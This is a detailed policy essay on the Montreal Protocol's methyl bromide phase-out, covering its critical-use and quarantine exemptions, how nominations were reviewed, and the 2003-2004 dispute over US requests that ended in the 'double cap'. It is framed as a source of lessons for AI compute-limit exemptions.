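# Methyl bromide exemptions after the phase-out, and their lessons for exemptions from AI compute limits

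## The methyl bromide ban and the uses left out of it

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless gas that kills most of what lives in soil, stored grain or timber shipments, including fungi, weeds, insects, roundworms and rodents. It also destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, therefore agreed to stop producing and consuming it, from 2005 in developed countries and from 2015 in developing ones. They left two main exemptions. The first was for critical uses, mostly in farming and food storage, for which the members had to approve a fixed tonnage each year. The last request came in 2025. The second, which has never had a limit, is for quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Quarantine treatments target pests that an area does not have, or has only in part and under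 official control. Pre-shipment treatments are other treatments done shortly before export to meet an official requirement. Together, these uses still took about 8,000 tonnes in 2024.

A compute limit for AI is a legal ceiling or trigger set by the number of calculations used to train or run a model. Anyone who drafts one has to decide how to treat research and safety work that would cross it. For methyl bromide, the same governments tried both a yearly allowance and an exclusion from the count, and the results of both are on record.

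### Soil, stored goods and cargo

Before planting strawberries, growers inject methyl bromide about two feet into the soil and cover the ground with plastic sheeting. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates in *Methyl Bromide* that 50 to 95 percent of the gas still reaches the atmosphere. Millers and warehouse owners used it to fumigate their buildings and stocks of grain and dried fruit. In international trade, fumigators use it to treat logs for wood-boring insects, and grapes, asparagus and nuts for any pests they might carry. The work is dangerous at close range because high concentrations can make the nervous system and lungs fail.

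What growers liked was the breadth. One treatment dealt with soil diseases, pests and weeds together, and no single substitute matched it across the board. Pizano (2014), in *Phasing-out Methyl Bromide in Developing Countries*, names the high-value crops on which farmers mainly used it: strawberries, tomatoes, peppers, cut flowers and tobacco seedlings. Quarantine officers had a further reason. A treatment at the border has to satisfy an official requirement as well as kill the insect, and methyl bromide often did both. In some countries legislation even named it as the chemical for a particular purpose, as an expert told delegates at a preparatory meeting in July 1992, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Seventh Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1992). (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty.)

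Even so, the gas was not indispensable everywhere. Pizano points out that Brazil built a strawberry industry and Colombia a cut-flower industry without it, and that India and China never adopted it for routine protection of grain, relying chiefly on phosphine, another fumigant, and on insecticides. The Netherlands had almost stopped using it on soil by 1992 because of its toxicity, and its growers had turned to steam and to growing plants in substrate. So when growers elsewhere claimed to need methyl bromide, their claims usually depended on their particular crop, climate and costs, which is part of why the claims later took so much work to judge.

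### What the bromine does

Methyl bromide damages the ozone layer after it drifts up into the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light breaks the molecule apart and frees its bromine atom. The bromine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and bromine monoxide. Further reactions then release the bromine to destroy more ozone, so a small amount does a lot of harm. In 1992, the scientists advising the treaty's members estimated that bromine destroys ozone about 40 times as efficiently as chlorine, the ozone-destroying element in the better-known chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

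The treaty expresses a substance's effect on ozone as a single number, its ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone that a tonne of the substance destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a once-common refrigerant and propellant with a value of 1. Methyl bromide entered the treaty in 1992 at 0.7. The treaty's members lowered the figure to 0.6 in 1995, and UNEP's *Annex E*, the treaty's entry for the chemical, gives that value. It is far below the factor of 40 because much of the gas never reaches the stratosphere. Methyl bromide lasts about two years or less in the atmosphere, while some CFCs last up to a century.

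Opponents of controls cited methyl bromide's short lifetime in the atmosphere as a reason not to treat it like a CFC. To scientists, it meant that a cut would help the ozone layer quickly, within the decade or two when they expected ozone loss to peak. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records their estimate that man-made methyl bromide could account for 5 to 10 percent of the ozone loss of the previous 10 to 20 years. Companies had sold about 63,000 tonnes in 1990, and roughly half of that escaped into the air. The scientists estimated that eliminating man-made methyl bromide would protect the ozone layer about as much as ending CFCs and carbon tetrachloride 1.5 to 3 years sooner. They also acknowledged that they understood bromine in the atmosphere much less well than chlorine, and that nobody had yet properly measured natural emissions from the oceans.

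### Who decides, and what they count

The parties to the treaty are states and the European Union. Developing countries with a later phase-out schedule are called Article 5 parties, after the article that grants the delay, and the rest are called developed-country parties. The parties make decisions at a yearly conference, the Meeting of the Parties, and an Open-ended Working Group does the preparatory work. A secretariat within UNEP collects their data. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the Assessment Panel) and, beneath it, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (the Methyl Bromide Committee) give technical advice and make recommendations, but the parties decide. The Methyl Bromide Committee reviews requests for critical uses and tracks exempt uses. It still has work to do, and the methyl bromide chapter in UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*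 (2026) covers quarantine and pre-shipment consumption and the search for substitutes.

The quantity under control is consumption, and the word has a special meaning here. UNEP's *Article 1*, the treaty's list of definitions, gives it as

consumption = production + imports − exports

where production leaves out anything that a factory turns entirely into other chemicals (feedstock) and anything that an approved technology destroys. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each party then multiplies the tonnage by the ozone-depleting potential to get its "calculated level".

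Suppose companies in a developed country make 1,000 tonnes in 1999, of which 100 become feedstock. The country also imports 200 tonnes and exports 300 to other parties, so its consumption is 900 + 200 − 300 = 800 tonnes. Subtracting the 150 tonnes that fumigators use for quarantine leaves 650 tonnes, or 390 after multiplying by 0.6. If the country's 1991 consumption, calculated the same way, was 900 tonnes (540 weighted), the 1999 limit of 75 percent allows 675 tonnes (405 weighted), and the country complies. If quarantine use counted, its consumption would be 800 tonnes and it would be in breach. If quarantine fumigation doubled to 300 tonnes and imports rose by 150 tonnes to supply it, the total counted against the limit would still be 650 tonnes.

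The weight of 0.6 doesn't affect whether a party complies, because it multiplies both its consumption and its limit. It matters for comparing methyl bromide with other chemicals and for reading tables, since some give weighted figures and others plain ones (UNEP asks parties to report plain metric tonnes). A tonne counts as consumption in the year a company makes or imports it, even if it then sits unused in a cylinder for five years.

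### From a freeze to zero

UNEP's *Article 2H*, the treaty's article on methyl bromide, sets the limits, and Article 5 sets those for Article 5 parties. Each limit is a percentage of a past level, called the baseline. The same percentages apply to production.

| From 1 January | Developed-country parties (baseline: 1991) | Article 5 parties (baseline: average of 1995 to 1998) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100% | no limit yet |
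| 1999 | 75% | no limit yet |
| 2001 | 50% | no limit yet |
| 2002 | 50% | 100% |
| 2003 | 30% | 100% |
| 2005 | 0, apart from critical uses | 80% |
| 2015 | 0, apart from critical uses | 0, apart from critical uses |

Pizano puts the baselines at 56,084 metric tonnes for all developed-country parties combined and 15,867 for Article 5 parties. The developed countries' ceiling therefore fell to about 42,100 tonnes in 1999, 28,000 in 2001 and 16,800 in 2003. The 20 percent cut for Article 5 parties lowered their ceiling to about 12,700 tonnes.

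Pizano also dates the developed countries' schedule to 1992, but the text that the parties adopted that year in Copenhagen, UNEP's *Annex III* (1992), only froze consumption at the 1991 level. In 1995 the parties set an end date of 2010. In 1997 they moved it forward to 2005, with steeper cuts along the way, and set 2015 for Article 5 parties. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lists these changes in sequence, along with one from 1999 that limited the ban. It let producers in developed countries keep making the gas after 2005 for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties, up to 80 percent of their average annual production for that purpose between 1995 and 1998. That allowance ended in 2015.

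The parties could move this fast because they can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by an adjustment, which needs no new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which is slower and binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties added methyl bromide by amendment in 1992, and after that they needed only adjustments to tighten its limits.

### Permission by decision, or exclusion from the count

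The two exemptions sit close together in Article 2H and work in quite different ways. Paragraph 5 sets the limit at zero, "save to the extent that the Parties decide" to permit what is necessary for uses they agree to be critical. A government that wants such a use sends in a critical-use nomination, a request for a stated tonnage for a stated purpose, and what the parties grant in reply is the critical-use exemption. According to Pizano it lasts one year. Paragraph 6 contains no procedure at all. It provides only that the calculated levels of consumption and production "shall not include" the amounts a party uses for quarantine and pre-shipment. (Feedstock also escapes the limits, through the definition of production, but there a factory turns the gas into something else and little of it should reach the air.)

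In 2006, the same imaginary country has a limit of zero. If the Meeting of the Parties grants it a critical use of 50 tonnes for strawberries, the limit rises to 50 for that year, then returns to zero unless the parties vote for more. The country's quarantine fumigators can use 150 tonnes, or 300, without affecting the limit. Their use continues without a vote, and the parties could end it through the treaty only by changing the text of the article.

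The quarantine clause is older than the methyl bromide ban. It appears in the Copenhagen text of 1992, when the only control was a freeze and no critical-use clause existed, and every later adjustment kept its wording. In 1992 the parties agreed to exclude a fairly small use (about 10 percent of world consumption in the early 1990s, by Pizano's figure) from a cap at 1991 levels. They probably saw that a ban might follow, since the options before them included ending all uses except quarantine and pre-shipment by the end of the century. Even so, no party had to argue for an unlimited exception to a total ban, because no total ban was yet on offer.

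The reason they gave was trade in farm goods and the pests that travel with it. In the July 1992 debate, according to UNEP's record, many delegations from both rich and poor countries called the gas "absolutely essential" for quarantine and warned that a ban would seriously harm agricultural trade. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, added that there were no satisfactory substitutes for quarantine fumigation, and in November he proposed exempting it, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Eighth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1992). Two decades later, Pizano gave the same explanation, that a diverse range of these treatments had no alternative at the time.

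That case was reasonable in 1992, though parts of it were weaker than they sounded. Tolba told delegates that quarantine was the main use in developing countries. Yet those countries' baseline for 1995 to 1998, which excludes quarantine, was nearly 16,000 tonnes. If quarantine made up a tenth of world consumption in 1990, it used only about 6,000 tonnes worldwide. Consumption may have shifted in between, but probably not by enough to make the claim true. The delegates also heard that pilot experiments in New Zealand had captured and recycled over 90 percent of the gas from quarantine fumigation. Fumigators who need methyl bromide to kill a beetle do not necessarily need to release it afterwards, but the 1992 clause made no use of that distinction. A speaker from a non-governmental organisation opposed any quarantine exemption and said that loopholes for essential uses would turn the phase-out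 into a sham.

The argument for critical uses was about food and the people who grow it. In 1992, delegations used it to oppose any control on methyl bromide. They called the gas extremely important for soil and for stored grain and fruit, and in November they spoke of the millions of farmers in developing countries who depended on it. When the parties agreed on an end date in 1995, they addressed the same concern in a narrower clause for "critical agricultural uses". The food supply argument fits stored grain much better than cut flowers or tobacco seedlings. For most soil uses, the concern was more simply that growers faced losses if the gas was withdrawn before a workable replacement arrived. In 1997, the same adjustment that brought the end date forward by five years also removed the word "agricultural", which left room for mills and warehouses as well as fields.

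## How a use is judged critical

The parties wrote the tests for a critical use in 1997, at the meeting that brought the end date forward to 2005. The whole text, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, fits on one page. A use counts as critical only if the nominating party determines that:

- the lack of methyl bromide for that use "would result in a significant market disruption", and
- the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances.

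Even then, the parties should permit new production or imports only if:

- users have taken all technically and economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions,
- existing stocks cannot supply enough methyl bromide of sufficient quality, and
- the party shows "an appropriate effort" to evaluate alternatives, bring them to market and get them approved.

So a use can be critical and still earn no tonnage, for instance because companies already hold enough gas in storage.

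### What the words leave open

The parties never defined "significant market disruption". It could mean a national shortage, a jump in the price of strawberries or the closure of a few nurseries, and they set no threshold for any of these. They also left the finding to the government that wants the exemption, and asked the Assessment Panel to review every test except this one. On the form in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005), an official ticks yes or no beside a sentence stating that the party has made the finding, and signs underneath. In further guidance agreed in 2004, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, the parties invited governments to explain their finding but did not require them to, so in practice a government mostly just declares that it meets the market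 test.

The party also makes the first finding on alternatives, but the experts check that one. The result depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible", "available", "acceptable" and "suitable", none of which the parties defined in 1997. They clarified some terms in the 2004 guidance. An alternative is any practice or treatment that growers can use in place of methyl bromide, so steam counts as well as another gas. It is available if the market offers enough of it and users can get it, taking regulation into account. If regulators have not approved a product, or restrict it locally, the committee should recommend the exemption unless something else is feasible. On health and the environment, the committee accepts a national regulator's approval as sufficient, as it describes in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and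 Related Issues* (2022).

The rule on unapproved products is fair to growers, who cannot use what the law forbids, and the parties acknowledged that a government does not always control the approval process. But the rule means that a party's own regulators can create the need for the exemption it seeks. By 2022 this was the usual situation. The committee noted that feasible alternatives existed for virtually every application of methyl bromide, and that local or national rules often determined whether growers could use them.

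The remaining tests vary in how much they demand. Minimising use and emissions is fairly easy to check, because for soil it mostly depends on plastic film and dose. The stocks test has no rule on how much a company may keep back for other customers, so governments had to settle that when they issued permits. For research, a developed-country party must show that it has programmes to develop and deploy alternatives. An Article 5 party must show either that it will adopt feasible alternatives once it has confirmed that they suit its conditions, or that it has applied for help, for example from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for such work in developing countries. Nobody defined how much effort is "appropriate". The United States' *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003) cited $135.5 million that one agricultural research agency had spent by the end of 2002.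 That is a large sum, but it doesn't show whether growers are any closer to switching. From 2006 the parties therefore also wanted each nominating party to provide a national management strategy explaining how it would end the use.

### From the grower to the Meeting of the Parties

Growers and millers must apply to their own government, which decides what to send on to the treaty bodies. In the United States they had to apply every year, and EPA's notice for 2016, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, asked even past applicants to submit their evidence again. Growers with similar soil, pests and climate could apply as a group, and under the *2009 Application for Critical Use Exemption of Methyl Bromide* the group supplied economic data for a typical member. That saved paperwork, but reviewers who saw only a typical member's data could miss growers who could have switched cheaply.

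The government's own review can remove most of the requested tonnage. In 2003 the United States had more than 45 reviewers, and two separate teams looked at each application. In a later worksheet, the *2010 Methyl Bromide Usage Newer Numerical Index (BUNNIE)* (2008), applicants' requests for 2010 fall from about 13,000 tonnes to about 4,000. Not all such cuts reflect doubts about need. The EPA economist Wolverton (2014) explains in *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* that the agency tried to remove land that appeared in two applications and land that growers had added since 2005. The cuts also varied by state. For 2010, EPA put forward everything California's strawberry growers had requested and 28 percent of what Florida's had, largely because California restricted the main alternative.

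Nominations reach the Ozone Secretariat by 24 January. The parties set the rest of the year's schedule in the 2004 guidance. Subgroups of the Methyl Bromide Committee read the nominations in February, and the committee sends its questions by 7 March to the nominating party, which has three weeks to answer. In April the committee meets and recommends the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or declares itself "unable to assess" the nomination and explains what is missing. The Assessment Panel reviews the result, and the Secretariat publishes it in mid-May.

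These recommendations are interim. In July the party can meet the committee alongside the Open-ended Working Group. It has until early August to supply missing information or appeal against a cut, and the committee meets again late that month to reconsider those cases. The committee publishes its final report in early October, and the Meeting of the Parties decides late in the year. The committee works by consensus, and members with a stake are expected to stand aside. In 2022 its Australian co-chair, Ian Porter, withdrew from the recommendation on Australia's nomination.

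Under the guidance, the party requesting an exemption bears the burden of proof. The parties softened that rule considerably by also placing requirements on the committee. If the committee proposes a cut, it must cite evidence that an alternative works in similar circumstances, and if it treats two countries differently for the same use, it must explain why. A party that plausibly claims to have unusual soil can therefore make a cut harder to justify.

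The evidence is also old by the time the gas is used. The parties decide so late in the year that the handbook advises governments to nominate a use two years or more before they need the gas, and Wolverton describes EPA doing its economic analysis three years ahead. If an approved alternative is withdrawn in the meantime, or pests become resistant to it, a party can ask the Meeting of the Parties to reconsider the amount.

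### Turning a claim into tonnes

For soil uses, the tonnage comes from three numbers:

tonnes = hectares treated × share of that land with no feasible alternative × dose ÷ 100

The dose is in grams of methyl bromide per square metre. One gram per square metre is 10 kilograms, or 0.01 tonnes, per hectare, which is why the calculation divides by 100. For a repeat nomination, the committee also compares the result with the last amount the parties approved.

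The party supplies the area and argues for the share. On the dose, the committee has assumptions of its own, which the parties approve and which it applies unless a party shows that its circumstances differ. These are the maximum doses it has used since 2009, in grams of methyl bromide per square metre:

| Use | Barrier film, soil diseases | Barrier film, nutsedge | No barrier film, soil diseases | No barrier film, nutsedge |
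|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries and vegetables | 12.5 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| Nurseries, replanted orchards, ornamental plants | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 26 |

The committee assumes that growers use barrier film, plastic sheeting that lets through much less gas than ordinary polythene, so a lower dose stays in the soil long enough to work. It reduces the nomination if they do not. It also assumes that they mix methyl bromide with chloropicrin, another fumigant, in roughly equal parts for soil diseases or two to one for nutsedge, a weed that is hard to kill. In the early 1990s the usual product was 98 percent methyl bromide. Spreading 400 kilograms per hectare of that product under ordinary film delivers 39.2 grams of methyl bromide per square metre, while 200 kilograms of an equal mixture under barrier film delivers 10. In trials between 1996 and 2008, 10 grams under barrier film worked as well in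 many situations as more than 20 grams under ordinary film.

When growers fumigate only the planting beds, the committee counts the area of the treated strips. If the party hasn't stated that area, the committee assumes it is 67 percent of the field.

Most of the exceptions concern regulation. The committee accepts higher doses where national law prescribes them, and does not assume barrier film where the law forbids it. For certified nursery plants, which have to be almost free of disease, it accepts up to 20 grams per square metre even with barrier film. Australia's last users grew strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers, on 119 hectares of heavy clay at Toolangi in Victoria. They used 25 grams per square metre without barrier film, or 29.75 tonnes in total (119 × 25 ÷ 100), very close to what the parties approved in most years of the 2010s. At 20 grams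 the same land would have needed 23.8 tonnes, a difference of about 6 tonnes a year, which was more than Canada's entire nomination. The committee accepted the higher dose because Australia had a regulation against lowering it and had also submitted data showing that lower doses worked less well.

### A nursery on Prince Edward Island

In January 2022 Canada nominated 5.017 tonnes for 2023, for a single grower of strawberry runners on Prince Edward Island. The grower used a mixture of two parts methyl bromide to one part chloropicrin, under barrier film, at 20 grams of methyl bromide per square metre. The land divides by stage of production:

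| Stage | Hectares | Tonnes at 20 g/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation plants | 2.00 | 0.400 |
| Next generation, sold as runner tips | 10.93 | 2.186 |
| Next generation, sold with bare roots | 12.15 | 2.430 |
| Total | 25.08 | 5.016 |

The calculated total matches the nomination to within about a kilogram. The dose met the committee's standard for certified plants. At the ordinary nursery dose of 15 grams, the total would have been 3.76 tonnes, so the higher dose for certified plants accounted for a quarter of the request. The main disagreement was over the share of land with no alternative, which Canada in effect put at 100 percent.

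Chloropicrin on its own was an obvious alternative. Growers in neighbouring provinces used it, but the island's government refused permits because the island draws its drinking water from the ground and its soil is sandy. The committee found the refusal hard to understand, because the permitted methyl bromide mixture was one-third chloropicrin and its label carried the same groundwater warning. The labels of 19 of the 54 other pesticide ingredients that the island's growers bought carried the warning too. The committee also cited a survey of 13 sites in the region that had detected no chloropicrin. It described this as a survey of groundwater, but the study's title refers to surface water, which weakens the evidence. Annual tests of the grower's own wells are better evidence. Since 2015 they had never found either chemical at or above 5 micrograms per litre, although they covered only the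 use of chloropicrin as a third of the mixture.

The other alternative was to grow the plants indoors without soil. Canada had tested this and put the cost at 13 cents a plant in 2020, against 7 cents for growing them outdoors without soil. Hail, drought and crows had spoiled early outdoor trials, and later harvests were up to three weeks late. Indoor plants would not sell for more, so each mother plant would have to produce at least 40 young plants instead of 20 to cover the difference, and more to pay for the greenhouse. By 2021 the cost had fallen to 10 cents, and two varieties averaged 35 young plants per mother plant.

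The committee declared itself unable to assess the nomination, because Canada's last national strategy dated from November 2005 and had no date for stopping. The tonnage had fallen by only 244 kilograms since 2011. The committee might instead have recommended the full amount, because the province forbade the cheap alternative and the legal one still lost money, or a smaller amount, because there had been what it called more than 20 years to develop soilless growing. After the second round of review, the parties approved 4.650 tonnes.

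Two years later Canada asked for 2.850 tonnes for 2025, enough for about 14 hectares at the same dose, and attached a plan to stop. In the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee recommended the full amount. The island still banned the use of chloropicrin on its own, though it had authorised a trial. But Canada's view of the greenhouse had changed. The grower could now expect to recover its cost by 2031, and the government no longer considered the extra expense a reason to delay.

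The committee treated South Africa's nomination in the 2022 round in much the same way. South Africa asked for 20 tonnes to fumigate houses against wood-boring beetles. The committee thought another gas, sulfuryl fluoride, was suitable in every case, but it cut only the 1 tonne meant for owners who wanted to protect timber. It recommended the other 19 because mortgage lenders could require a certificate of treatment when a house changed hands, and because South Africa had promised that this would be its last request. In both cases, a credible end date seems to have counted at least as much as strict proof that no alternative existed.

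### How large a loss is too large

The parties never set a threshold for how much an alternative can cost growers before it is no longer economically feasible. In 2004 they listed things to measure, including purchase costs, yields, gross and net revenue, and the loss per kilogram of methyl bromide requested. The committee supplied a threshold in 2010. As Wolverton quotes it, an alternative is not financially feasible if it reduces "gross margins" by more than around 15 to 20 percent.

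California's strawberries show how much depends on the meaning of that phrase. These are EPA's estimates per acre for the 2006 to 2008 seasons, comparing methyl bromide with the most promising alternative, a mixture of chloropicrin and 1,3-dichloropropene:

| Per acre | Methyl bromide | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Yield (pounds) | 43,215 | 37,165 |
| Price per pound | $0.69 | $0.66 |
| Gross revenue | $29,818 | $24,362 |
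| Operating costs | $24,334 | $23,659 |
| Net revenue | $5,484 | $702 |

The grower loses $4,782 an acre. That is 16 percent of gross revenue, which is within the committee's range and so does not decide whether the use is critical. It is also 87 percent of net revenue, which is far above the range. EPA reported the loss as a percentage of gross revenue, and Wolverton uses the same measure when comparing another alternative with the committee's threshold. Net revenue looks like the more natural measure, though, because gross margin in farm accounts usually means revenue minus variable costs.

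Neither version works well for a crop with thin margins. If the limit is 15 percent of net revenue, a loss of $823 an acre makes an alternative infeasible, though that is under 3 percent of the grower's sales and a slightly bad harvest could cause the same loss. If the limit is 20 percent of gross revenue, a grower could lose $5,964 an acre, more than the entire profit, and the alternative would still count as feasible.

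The estimate also depends heavily on an assumed 14 percent drop in yield, which accounts for most of the loss. EPA chose cautious values for the drop because published results varied widely. Wolverton concludes in retrospect that the assumed drop was probably too high, and that growers who switched did so without large harm to production in the main strawberry areas. If the drop had been 7 percent, with prices and costs unchanged, the loss would have been about 9 percent of gross revenue and the alternative would have passed on EPA's measure, though the loss would still have been about half of net revenue. Such a test should state both the percentage and what it is measured against, and include a plan to check the forecast against what happens to those who switch.

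Some economists object to this approach because it counts only growers' losses. A tonne of methyl bromide does the same damage to the ozone layer whether the grower who uses it is near ruin or making a good profit. Decanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the “Critical Use” of Methyl Bromide under the Montreal Protocol*, propose also counting the benefit of compliance, measured by what people would pay to avoid the damage. Wolverton cites a similar criticism from 2008, that the committee focused on effects on industry and left out health and the environment. The parties' list already included one figure needed to compare costs and benefits, the loss per kilogram of methyl bromide. But the parties had agreed to grant exemptions where alternatives were infeasible. Weighing costs against benefits would have changed that agreement, because growers with no workable substitute could then have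 been denied exemptions.

### Should the bar be lower than for other chemicals?

The United States argued in its 2003 nomination that the committee had to respect the difference between the exemption tests for methyl bromide and for other ozone-depleting substances. For the others, the older essential-use exemption required a use to be "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society". For methyl bromide, the parties required only that a lack of it would cause a significant market disruption, and they let each government judge that for itself. The United States regarded this difference as deliberate, recalling that many countries in the 1997 talks had wanted to phase out methyl bromide "and not agriculture".

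There were also practical reasons for the newer procedure. Most chemical substitutes for methyl bromide are highly toxic, so a hasty switch could replace one hazard with a worse one. A company typically spent 7 to 10 years gathering data on a new pesticide, and the national review took about 38 months more. The older procedure also largely assumed that an alternative that worked in one place would work everywhere, but a fumigant can work in one soil and climate and fail in another.

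The United States was right about the wording. Its nomination covered turfgrass, which would hardly have counted as critical to the functioning of society. But its practical reasons support a narrower conclusion. Toxicity, slow approval and local conditions all affect whether a grower has a usable alternative, and the test on alternatives already allows for them. They justify judging each case on local evidence, but not accepting weaker evidence or continuing an exemption once an alternative is ready. In the 2004 guidance, the parties similarly called exemptions "temporary derogations" that apply only until feasible alternatives exist, and insisted on full compliance with Decision IX/6.

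The last nominations support part of each position. Growers elsewhere in Australia raised strawberry runners without methyl bromide, but the substitutes did perform badly in Toolangi's cold, heavy clay. On Prince Edward Island, the main obstacle was a provincial permit.

### Emergencies

The ordinary review takes most of a year, which is too slow for a sudden outbreak. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, also from 1997, a party facing "an emergency event" may consume up to 20 tonnes and need only notify the Secretariat. The Secretariat and the Assessment Panel afterwards judge the use by the ordinary criteria and report to the next Meeting of the Parties, which can give guidance for future emergencies and reconsider the 20-tonne limit. The parties did not define an emergency, limit how many a party may claim, or set a penalty for a use later judged not critical.

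No party had used the 20-tonne emergency allowance by mid-2005, according to the committee's handbook. The allowance was tiny compared with the 16,050 tonnes of critical uses that the parties had approved for that year. By 2022 Australia and Canada together were nominating only 19.5 tonnes, so one emergency could have exceeded everything the developed countries asked for. Canada carried out what it called an emergency fumigation in May 2020, after bad conditions had interrupted the previous autumn's work. It used 1.46 tonnes, all left over from the year before.

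## The dispute over the United States' requests

The first serious test of the critical-use rules came before the ban began. By November 2003, twelve developed countries had requested exemptions for about 14,900 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, and the United States accounted for two-thirds of the total. It requested 9,921 tonnes for 2005 and 9,445 tonnes for 2006, for sixteen uses, including tomatoes, strawberries and turfgrass. Over the next two years, the parties argued about how much of this to grant, how many years to approve at a time, and how much new methyl bromide companies could produce.

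### A request above the existing limit

Critics who said that the United States wanted to undo a cut it had already made were right about what it requested. In 2003 and 2004 the treaty allowed each developed country 30 percent of its 1991 baseline. EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* (2008) puts the American baseline at about 25,500 tonnes, so the limit was about 7,650 tonnes. The request for 2005, the first year of the ban, was 39 percent of the baseline, which exceeded that limit by some 2,270 tonnes, or 30 percent. The request for 2006 also exceeded it, at 37 percent of the baseline.

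Their claim was weaker if they meant that growers would use more. The 30 percent limit covered production and net imports, whereas the nomination was an estimate of what growers would need. In 2003 and 2004 growers could supplement new supply with gas that companies had stored earlier. In its nomination the United States acknowledged that companies might have built up stocks to soften the 2003 cut. It did not know how much they held, but it expected the stocks to run out by the end of 2004. If that guess was right, companies would have had to make or import all 9,921 tonnes, so new supply would have risen by 30 percent even if farm use had stayed level.

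The nomination also compared the methyl bromide request with the United States' 1996 request to exempt 4,390 tonnes of CFCs for asthma inhalers, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The United States calculated that the methyl bromide request came to 3,783 weighted tonnes, 14 percent less, using a recent Assessment Panel estimate of 0.38 for methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential. With the treaty's value of 0.6, the request comes to about 5,950 weighted tonnes, 36 percent more than the CFC request.

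### Deadlock in Nairobi

When the parties met in Nairobi in November 2003, the expert advice had left much unsettled. The Methyl Bromide Committee had created a category called "noted" for cases where it could not see why an alternative would fail but accepted the government's word that it would. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) lists 47 such nominations, totalling 10,514 tonnes. The committee had recommended about a third of the American request and given the rest only qualified support, according to CBS News' *Impasse On Ozone Curbs*. Claudia McMurray, who led the American delegation, wanted the parties to approve the full request and said that her government had already "knocked the number way down" when it reviewed growers' requests.

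The European Community proposed that no country's critical uses should exceed 30 percent of its baseline, the limit then in force. Some of its own members also requested large amounts, and Italy had to agree to reduce a request that exceeded 30 percent. The United States replied that a 30 percent ceiling had no legal basis, and Canada said it went beyond the wording of the treaty. Japan thought 30 percent was too high. These exchanges appear in *Montreal Protocol MOP 15* (2003), a summary by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations.

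The parties also disagreed about how long approvals should last. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted them to cover several years, so that the experts would not have to repeat their work. Norway, Switzerland and the committee wanted one-year approvals. The committee thought that longer ones might discourage people from developing and adopting alternatives.

A negotiating group met almost without a break from Monday to Friday and failed to agree. One delegate complained that the nominations tended to "phase in" methyl bromide. On the last day, the parties told the committee to classify its "noted" cases as "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess", and called the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history for March 2004.

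*Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide* (Morrissey 2004), a briefing for Congress, describes lawmakers who threatened to take the United States out of the treaty when other parties questioned whether the requested uses were essential. A House bill would have allowed production for critical uses at levels that EPA approved, and would have extended the 2005 allowance each year until 2015. The bill went no further than a hearing. If the United States had left the treaty, American companies would have lost the right to export methyl bromide to its members. Still, rumours of withdrawal were strong enough that the government restated its commitment to the treaty around the time of the March meeting.

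### Two caps in Montreal

By the time delegates arrived in Montreal, the committee had recommended 44 of the 47 "noted" nominations in whole or in part. For the United States it now supported 8,942 tonnes for 2005, 10 percent less than the request but still 35 percent of the baseline. The European ceiling of 30 percent would have cut this amount further.

The parties got around the problem by making two separate decisions. The treaty lets them permit the production or consumption "necessary to satisfy" critical uses, so they could first decide how much methyl bromide those uses needed, and then how much of that amount companies could newly make or import. Users would have to take the rest from stocks. Delegates called this the double cap. The United States explained it at informal talks the day before the meeting and included it in its own draft decision. Four months earlier, it had objected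 on legal grounds to a 30 percent ceiling proposed in Nairobi. That ceiling would have limited the exemption itself, while the new one limited only production and imports.

For the United States in 2005, the two caps worked out as follows:

| | Tonnes | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on new supply in 2003 and 2004 | about 7,650 | 30% |
| Original request for 2005 | 9,921 | 39% |
| Critical uses agreed in March 2004 | 8,942 | 35% |
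| New production and imports permitted | 7,659 | 30% |
| Difference, to come from stocks | 1,283 | 5% |

Both sides could accept this because American growers could use everything the committee had recommended, and the Europeans could say that new supply would not rise above the limit already in force. But in the year when the treaty's limit dropped to zero, the United States could still make and import as much methyl bromide as in the year before.

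The European Community accepted a much smaller cap of the same kind, with 3,910 tonnes of new supply for about 4,010 tonnes of uses. The other three countries could meet their whole exemptions from new supply. The critical uses agreed that week totalled about 13,400 tonnes, two-thirds of it for the United States.

Decision Ex.I/3, the agreement on quantities, requires a country to cover the difference between its two caps from stocks that it "has recognized to be available", and to stop further use of stocks for those purposes once the total reaches the amount of the exemption. The government that wanted the exemption therefore also judged how much of its companies' stock was available. If companies held far more than 1,283 tonnes, the cap on new supply did not automatically fall, even though the older criteria allowed new production only where stocks were insufficient. The Earth Negotiations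 Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2004) reported that several participants thought the arrangement would depend on precise accounting for stocks.

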